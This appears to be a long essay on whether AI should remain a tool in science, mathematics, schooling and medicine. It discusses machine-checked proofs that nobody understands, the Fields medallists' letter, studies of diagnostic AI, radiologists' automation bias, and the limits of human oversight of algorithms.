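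One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a whole class of optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even slightly better approximations than a standard method does. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, he quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. It used a strange recursive construction that she called "alien craziness", and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

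Such proofs can be too long even to read. The November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check more cases than any person could, and their colleagues argued about whether this was a proof or only showed that the theorem was true. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program. With the Unique Games proof, a computer can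 verify every step, but at first no human knew the strategy.

The two cases differ in degree, since nobody grasped every case of the four-colour proof either. A field could still keep track of which results nobody can explain. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether any human can explain an AI's result, and to say when an argument relies on a result that nobody can explain. They also want funders to pay for work on understanding these results, starting with those that many other findings depend on or whose failure would do the most damage. OpenAI has promised to fund work of this kind, through workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

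Such labels will be wrong if scientists misjudge their own understanding. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. They also argued that these illusions can hide the growth of a monoculture, in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others. They did not measure how often this happens, but their argument implies that an honest author could read a fluent explanation from an AI and mistakenly label a result "understood". Heidari and Mohseni suggest having other people ask questions, as examiners and reviewers already do, because someone who can't answer them will probably be found out.

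### What mathematicians want from a proof

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies were harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on his blog, and thousands of mathematicians soon added their names.

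Tao and the other medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving a problem is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". Before AI, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that this process will break down as statements marked true or false arrive faster than anyone can work through them. They do not want to keep AI out of mathematics and say it could enhance genuine study.

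In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp and use elsewhere. They argue that the two used to come together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. They therefore describe OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, as an answer but not yet a solution.

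They are equally critical of ideas without proof. When William Thurston published a major insight about three-dimensional spaces with incomplete proofs, two critics complained that it had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Valuing understanding is therefore no reason to neglect verification, because a mathematician who wants to understand the Unique Games proof is better off knowing that it is correct.

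Some people who value understanding don't agree that it is the goal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell the problem-solvers, among whom he seems to place himself at least partly, that their temperament was wrong. His objection is more of a problem for the medallists, who speak of a single primary goal, than for Heidari and Mohseni, who claim only that understanding is one aim that science cannot do without.

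M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had been too easy on their own profession. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) on the site Proofs and Prompts, he pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they produced, and wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming so efficient at producing them.

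### Trusting an AI as people trust experts

Scientists already take most of science on trust. A chemist who uses a statistical test has usually never seen a proof of the theorem behind it, so it is not obvious why a proof from an AI should worry her. The philosopher Ortmann has argued that relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when the chemist trusts a statistician, there is still a person who has the understanding and whom others can question and hold to account. If no human understands the AI's proof, there is no such person. This is a good reply about the community, but it makes little difference to the chemist, who is taking somebody's word either way. It also applies only to results that remain unexplained. Once an AI has helped one statistician understand its proof thoroughly, the chemist is back to trusting a human expert.

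A bolder objection is that the AI could be that expert. If AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, the objection goes, they should count as members of the scientific community, and their understanding as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human purposes, and that understanding serves those purposes only when humans have it. If only AI understood nature, people would have control over nature that they could not examine.

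This reply is weaker than it looks because it depends on how Heidari and Mohseni define the aim of science. They define it as *human* understanding, so an AI's understanding cannot count towards it, however the community treats its members. Someone who thinks science aims at understanding of any kind has no reason to accept that definition. Heidari and Mohseni also set aside whether AI systems might one day have purposes of their own that science should serve. The practical worry about control remains, and it is serious as long as nobody can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable and share human aims.

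### Letting an AI choose the questions

An AI that knew exactly what people valued might choose research questions better than funding agencies, which seldom consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni compare this choice to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, arguing over what to study is part of how a community works out what it cares about, and the community would lose that opportunity if an AI chose the questions without the argument.

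The analogy fits a decision about whether to study human embryos or how much to spend on a disease, but it fits a physicist's choice of the next experiment much less well, since nobody votes on that now. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices, and they admit that current practice falls short of their ideal. So their argument supports giving the public more say over research at least as strongly as it supports leaving the choice with scientists.

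### Understanding that science has already lost

Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, yet science still functions. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a related point in the other Proofs and Prompts reply. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major result in twentieth-century algebra, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen thinks expertise has always been selective, and that machine-checked proofs simply add to the results people can build on.

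Heidari and Mohseni agree that understanding is a matter of degree and that no one needs all of it, but they see two differences between earlier losses of understanding and those from AI. When researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the programmers and statisticians who built the software. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can now do the judging too. The group classification fits their account because understanding of it is spread across many mathematicians.

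They are right that AI can displace understanding without anyone else acquiring it, but that does not establish how often it will. Moshkovitz was using an AI to understand the Unique Games proof within hours. If people digest even a modest share of the new results, they may understand more mathematics than they would have without AI, even as the share of results they understand falls. Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as one sign of how dependent a field has become, but in this case the gap would grow without anyone losing understanding.

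Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become superb at proving theorems but stay poor at explaining them. It is a fair question, and the complaint that AI proofs are unreadable may well be out of date soon. But the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that better explanations would not be enough, because nobody can reach a deep understanding passively, however good the teacher or the book. People have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves. Better explanations would reduce the enormous effort an entire field needs to master a discovery, but would not remove it.

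### Do opaque models already put scientists out of control?

Humphreys worried about scientists' place in science before AI systems could write proofs, and Ratti reconstructs his reasons. Scientists usually keep control of a computer's work by translating it into the concepts of their own field. A biologist can match the parts of an ordinary model to genes or proteins and ask whether the links between them make biological sense. A deep neural network builds its own internal representation of the data, and may spread a single feature over many units, each of which also contributes to many other features. People may be unable to say what any part of it stands for, and some of what it picks up may correspond to no human concept. Scientists then can't translate the network's work into their own concepts, so they can't track it.

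Ratti first answers that this matters for some goals but not others. To explain how tumours develop, cancer researchers need a model whose parts they can match to biological mechanisms, and Ratti accepts that a large opaque model can't meet this need. But they also want to sort tumours into molecular types. They can check a proposed classification against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model arrived at it, so they remain in control for this purpose.

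He adds that people build these systems and have to make many scientific choices in doing so. They must decide, for instance, whether a tumour classifier should miss as few tumours as possible or raise as few false alarms as possible, since reducing one kind of error often increases the other. They must also decide what makes a set of patients "representative", and whether to include patchy records from a poor district that would otherwise be left out. People can debate these choices even if the network's inner workings are opaque.

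Ratti shows that Humphreys overstated the loss. But Ratti's first answer preserves control by changing the goal from explanation to classification, and explanation is what Heidari and Mohseni want to protect. If no biologist can explain a reliable classification of tumours, the finding is verified but not understood. Ratti himself warns that because opaque models are good for prediction but poor for explanation, biologists who adopt them may drift towards questions of prediction. He concludes that human control over such science can only be partial. Biologists could gradually stop asking why tumours grow even if their classifier passed every check.

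### In school, the pupil's understanding is the product

A cure that nobody can explain still cures people, but a school essay is useful only for what the pupil comes to understand by writing it. A teacher who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War already knows the causes. If an AI writes the essay, the pupil won't gain the understanding the assignment was meant to produce, however good the essay is.

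This makes the argument from understanding stronger in education than in research. Cohn gives the need for active work as the reason why mathematics classes set problems and doctoral students write dissertations. Gowers has a good example from his own childhood. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number *n* above 2, no two positive whole numbers raised to the power *n* add up to a third number raised to that power. He began with cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

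- the cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- the gaps between them: 7, 19, 37, 61
- the gaps between those: 12, 18, 24
- the gaps between those: 6, 6

He found by experiment that *n*th powers always end in a constant row like this, and that the constant is *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He did not prove the theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences, he understood them much better for having played with them himself. An AI that gave him a correct proof on the first afternoon would have answered his question and probably ended the investigation.

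Before using Heidari and Mohseni's test, a school has to change it to check what each pupil can explain and do, not only whether somebody in the room can. Scientists can divide understanding among themselves, but each pupil has to understand the material. If only one pupil in a class of thirty understands fractions, the lesson has failed the other twenty-nine, even if they can ask her.

This view does not rule out AI in the classroom. Heidari and Mohseni mostly leave tutoring aside, but they accept that people can acquire genuine understanding with AI's help. A pupil who has to explain to an AI why Russia mobilised in 1914, and then answer its objections, may well think harder. The argument is also weaker for marking than for writing, since a pupil does not understand less just because a machine proposed the mark. The teacher, however, may no longer notice that half the class has confused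 two treaties.

Doğan's complaint about universities applies to schools too. A school that says it cares about understanding but grades the finished essay gives pupils a good reason to hand in one written by AI.

### Keeping AI out altogether

Some people conclude that they should do certain work without AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, said in a statement welcoming the Leiden Declaration that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. He compared ideas to children, who need years of care, and added that he does not want his own children to be educated by AI. His statement appears in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

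To hand only the routine steps to an AI, a researcher has to know beforehand which steps are routine. The boy subtracting cubes could not have known that the subtraction would teach him more than the theorem. An AI's answer can also anchor a researcher's thinking, even when the answer is right. A mathematician who approves every line of an AI's argument is still using the AI fully as a tool, but might never have the different idea that another month of confusion would have produced.

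The Association for Human Mathematics also wants companies to abstain. In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), it objected that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The advisory group that OpenAI had consulted began its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models.

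A rule that everyone abstain from AI would have obvious problems. Nobody can see whether a colleague consulted an AI in private, so mainly honest people would follow the rule, and it would give up discoveries that people want. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* notes that the declaration Scholze praised does not call for a ban. But a field can keep its skills without all its members abstaining. It might be enough for some of them to work as Scholze does, and for students to do so until they are competent. Scholze can work this way because his reputation is secure. A young mathematician who tried it would be competing for jobs against people who publish with AI, and would need a hiring committee that cared about more than the number of theorems.

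## The view that people should step back where AI does better

People who reject the principle of keeping AI as a tool think AI should decide wherever tests show that it does a task better than people do, because whoever depends on the result is worse off if a less accurate human has the last word. Scholze mainly risks his own output when he works without AI, but a hospital that kept a more accurate AI out of its decisions would be taking a risk with its patients.

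The view is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly every study he could find. When William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons in 2000, clinicians were clearly more accurate in only eight. Meehl also described an exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Defenders of formulas answer that people who are allowed to overrule them do so far too often, because they mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

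In the moderate form of this view, people still choose the task, test the system and take responsibility for its use, as the language department did when it let software score vocabulary quizzes. Like that software, the AI can be under meaningful human control without being a tool.

### Accuracy

The most impressive recent evidence comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

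In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with a fever and low blood oxygen. They can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the exact diagnosis.

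MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and the panel mostly saved money. OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases alone, at $7,850 per case, and 79.9% when playing the panel, at $2,397 per case.

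Earlier tests usually gave the AI a neat summary and several answers to choose from. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Making the AI ask for the information it needs is a much better test of whether it could replace a doctor's judgement.

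The comparison still put the doctors at a disadvantage. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized the 2025 version for testing only 21 generalists and denying them textbooks and colleagues. The *Science* version allowed textbooks, which helped the doctors considerably but left them far behind, and it still did not let them consult colleagues. As EconoTimes points out, Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and a generalist with a baffling case would normally refer the patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are probably a fairer guide to everyday work, and the gap was smaller in those cases, though still large.

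Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study, from April, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients rather than simulated cases. The model matched the doctors and often beat them. In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. The patient had already been treated, so this tested the model's diagnosis but not its effect on recovery. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

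### Why adding a person may not help

Many people who accept these results would still want a doctor to decide with the AI's help, since the two together ought to know more than either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on 227 professional radiologists. Their paper opens with "We should stop training radiologists now," a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

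The radiologists estimated how likely it was that patients had various chest conditions, using cases from 324 former patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition without using clinical history. Some radiologists read the same sixty patients' cases with each of these four combinations of information, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the cases. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

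The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve the diagnoses, so the radiologists knew how to use information that the AI didn't have.

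Someone who reasoned perfectly would never expect to do worse with more information. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modelled how the radiologists' reasoning went wrong, using this equation:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would adjust the strength of the AI's evidence for what they already knew. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (*b* was smaller than *d*), a form of under-reliance that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

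Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI has noticed the same shadow, and its prediction also favours disease by 3 to 1. If the AI noticed nothing else, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, and may order treatment that the patient does not need. This double counting can leave the radiologist worse off than if they had never seen the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect by itself would only waste some of the AI's help.

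They then worked out who should diagnose each case once the AI has made its prediction, weighing the harm of mistakes against the cost of a radiologist's time. The best choice was usually either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction, and rarely a radiologist assisted by the AI.

This result only partly supports the view that people should step back, because it keeps the AI out of many decisions and people out of others. It also depends on the two errors radiologists make in combining the evidence. If they learned to combine it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance. The human contribution may still shrink, because language models can now read the clinical notes that gave the radiologists their advantage over CheXpert, which could read only images.

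Research on other tasks has found similar results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and to increase it when the person was. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text. All the experiments were done before 2024, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person to a decision will lower accuracy more often than it did then. But these results are averages over many ways of working together, and few of the experiments were designed to find the best one.

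### How uneven human judgement is

AI's errors are often measured against an ideal expert who doesn't exist. Real experts can disagree widely about the same work. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same English examination paper to high-school teachers across the United States, and the 142 who replied gave it marks ranging from 64 to 98 out of 100. Even Agarwal and colleagues had to average five specialists' judgments to get a standard they trusted.

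An AI system can apply the same criteria to every essay at any hour, and supporters of delegation think this alone is a reason to prefer it. But language models generate text partly at random, so the same essay may get a twelve on one run and a fourteen on the next. Changing the wording of the instructions can also change the mark. A school can remove much of this variation by having the system grade each essay ten times and averaging the marks, which would be far too expensive with teachers.

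Averaging removes only random scatter, however. If a grader is on average too harsh or too generous, that is bias, and it remains however many times the same grader reads the essay. Statisticians combine the two in a simple formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a student writes ten essays that each deserve 15 out of 20. Teachers give the right mark on average, but their marks have a standard deviation of 3, so their average squared error on one essay is 9. The AI always gives 13, so its average squared error is 4, and it looks like the better grader.

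The comparison changes if the school looks at the student's average for the year. If ten different teachers each grade one essay and their errors are independent, the squared error of the average falls to 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The AI's squared error is still 4, because it gave 13 every time. If it takes off those two marks because it undervalues unusual arguments, the same student will lose them in every course and at every school that uses the system. Consistency is a good reason to use AI for marking only if someone has checked its marks for systematic errors.

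### The cost of waiting

The moral case for delegation is strongest when people would die because of a delay. If a disease killed 50,000 people a year, and AI working alone could find a cure two years before a team that insisted on understanding every step, then waiting for the team would lead to 100,000 more deaths. It would be difficult to justify that delay to the families of the people who died.

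*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* addresses this objection first, and Heidari and Mohseni's main reply is that a society can use a discovery before it understands it. Their test governs which findings scientists may record as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. If an AI finds a drug and clinical trials show that it works, patients can take it at once, just as they take lithium, whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Finding out why the new drug works then becomes a priority.

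They add that giving up understanding has a downside too. They think that in the extreme case, humanity's survival depends on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.

Doctors can reasonably use a drug before anyone understands how it works, because a trial can show whether it is effective. This reasoning applies less neatly to an AI that diagnoses patients, because the AI gives a new answer for each person. Doctors would need to test the system as they test a drug, and again whenever the developer changed the model.

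The reply also leaves out cases in which understanding would slow down the research itself. For these, Heidari and Mohseni would let scientists hand even the investigation and its interpretation wholly to AI, on four conditions:

- the stakes are exceptional
- the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on it democratically
- the scientists disclose what they have done
- the results get priority for later study

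The second part of their test, human direction, still applies.

This is a large concession, because cancer and heart disease kill millions of people every year, and supporters of delegation could say that the stakes in much of medicine are always exceptional. An emergency also leaves no time for a democratic decision, unless a legislature has agreed beforehand on what would count as an emergency. Heidari and Mohseni accept that some cost remains whatever the rules, because money spent on explaining treatments that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. They think understanding is worth that cost, though a patient with an untreatable disease might well disagree.

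A new drug has to go through trials in patients, which take years however quickly the molecule was found. Where trials cause most of the delay, scientists can study the discovery in the meantime without adding much time, so few or no lives are lost by involving them.

### Oversight that makes bad systems look safe

Some critics of human oversight are not especially enthusiastic about AI. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggested that people are mostly unable to do so. He also argued that such policies do harm by making it acceptable to use faulty or controversial algorithms. For example, an agency that buys a poor system for predicting who will commit a crime can answer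 complaints by saying that an official makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for the system's mistakes, which is what Elish means by a crumple zone.

Supporters of delegation can use Green's evidence, but he reaches a different conclusion. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that their proposed oversight will work. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. If an agency cannot show that people would catch the algorithm's errors, Green's reasoning often counts against using it, whereas a supporter of delegation would ask whether it still made fewer errors than the officials.

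Later writers tried to make human oversight more effective. Johann Laux accepted in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argued that institutions should guard against this, as democracies do with politicians. He also distinguished oversight in which a person must make the decision from oversight in which a person can correct a decision the AI has made. Only the first kind keeps AI as a tool. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions.

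These proposals answer Green only if institutions carry them out and measure the results. A school can meet his demand on a small scale by adding some essays with deliberately wrong AI marks to a teacher's pile and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects almost none, her sign-off does more to protect the school's reputation than to protect her students.

### Who led the search for a new enzyme system?

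A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 seemed a good example of people stepping back. The company said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's response that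 it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

Both sides could be right about the facts they know, since two groups searching the same public databases with similar methods may find the same thing. Who led the search matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to hand its own searches to agents, though someone who cares only about results might say it doesn't matter if the enzymes are real. If a biologist at Anthropic told the agents where to look at a few crucial moments, a laboratory that copied the method without such a biologist would probably be disappointed. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle who led the search. It would also let a biologist explain how the result came about, as tracing requires.

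The agents had not finished the work either. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

### Goals and unfamiliar cases

Somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most, however accurate the AI is. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the best division of work between radiologists and AI depends on the cost in dollars of missing a disease. They cannot estimate this cost from their data, as they do everything else, so they calculate the best division for a range of values. The higher the price a hospital puts on a missed disease, the more of its radiologists' time it will pay for. The hospital cannot find the right price by testing accuracy. Supporters of delegation can reply that people should set the price and then leave the individual cases to the AI, which is sensible as long as those people know they have made this choice.

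It is harder to say who would notice if the AI began to fail. A test shows how well a system does on cases like those in the test. Nori and colleagues held back their 56 most recent cases to check that the models were not simply remembering published answers. This was a good precaution, but the same journal had chosen those puzzles in the same way as the rest, so they cannot show how the system would do with a new disease, or in a clinic that lacks half the tests it usually orders.

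In ordinary use, nobody has a set of correct diagnoses to check the AI against. Agarwal and colleagues note that follow-up care depends on the first diagnosis, so a patient the AI wrongly classifies as healthy may never have the scan that would reveal the mistake. To find such mistakes, a hospital that lets AI read its X-rays alone would have to keep giving some of them to radiologists who had not seen the AI's answer. Those radiologists would need years of practice, and fewer people would now be getting it if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016.

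## Do experts notice when the AI is wrong? Evidence from medicine

Keeping AI as a tool makes results safer only if the person judging its output can tell when it is wrong. Medicine has the best evidence on whether experts can do this. Researchers can recruit doctors with known training, give them old cases with known answers, and plant errors in the AI's advice, so they know which advice the doctors should reject. In most other fields, nobody can count the errors that checkers missed because nobody else found them.

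### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating helps decide what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

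The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

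The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human checker corrects. Here it was about 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced, so even the best group let through more than half the errors.

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated those twelve without one. The correct suggestions may have helped them, which would explain part of the gap. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. But the high error rate could also have made the radiologists more careful, since someone who keeps seeing odd suggestions has more reason to become suspicious than someone who sees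 one a month.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists examined twenty brain scans twice, with and without the AI's markings, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed.

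The three inexperienced readers were trainees with a year or less of practice on brain scans. The three moderately experienced readers were qualified radiologists, and the three very experienced ones were qualified specialists in brain imaging. Each group had thirty chances to say that a falsely marked artery certainly had no aneurysm:

| Readers | Said so without AI | Said so with AI |
|---|---|---|
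| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false alarms also led the trainees to recommend 21 follow-up MRIs instead of 9. Because everyone had also read the same scans without AI, this study does measure the harm from the false alarms.

The specialists may have resisted the AI's mistakes because they knew them well. The AI had mostly marked loops in arteries and small natural widenings where a branch begins, which a specialist can recognise by looking at the marked spot. A BI-RADS rating is harder to refute this way because it is a judgement of degree. But three specialists are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

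False alarms would be much more common in ordinary use than in this test, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm. If an AI found 95% of aneurysms and wrongly marked 10% of healthy people, then among 1,000 people it would correctly mark 19 and wrongly mark 98. A hospital that let trainees act on these marks would order many unnecessary scans, but it would also miss fewer aneurysms, because trainees in the test found 69% of them unaided and all of them with the AI.

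The experiment did not test what happens when the AI overlooks an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it might have missed. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes suggests that they should worry. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined sixty cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI's help. Specialists doing their usual kind of work may therefore overlook what the AI misses, even if they can dismiss its false alarms.

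### Doctors trained to question a language model

A language model usually gives its advice as a written diagnosis with reasons, not as a mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues tested this kind of advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

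Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical references and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians, who did not know which doctors had received the errors, scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

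Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only three of the six recommendations contained errors, the difference on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

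The course did not fully protect the doctors from the AI's mistakes, but it may have helped. Sánchez points out that everyone in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Researchers could measure its effect by giving half the doctors the course before the test and the other half afterwards. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used only trained doctors, because it was testing a different remedy.

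### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from any source has this effect. If so, a mistaken note from a colleague would have misled the doctors just as much, and the trial shows little about AI in particular.

A trial could answer this objection by giving another group of doctors the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but attributing them to a senior colleague. If they did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the cause would be bad advice, whatever its source. The trial should also include a group that gets no advice, because the 14-point difference is between doctors given good advice and doctors given bad advice, so it includes any improvement from the good advice.

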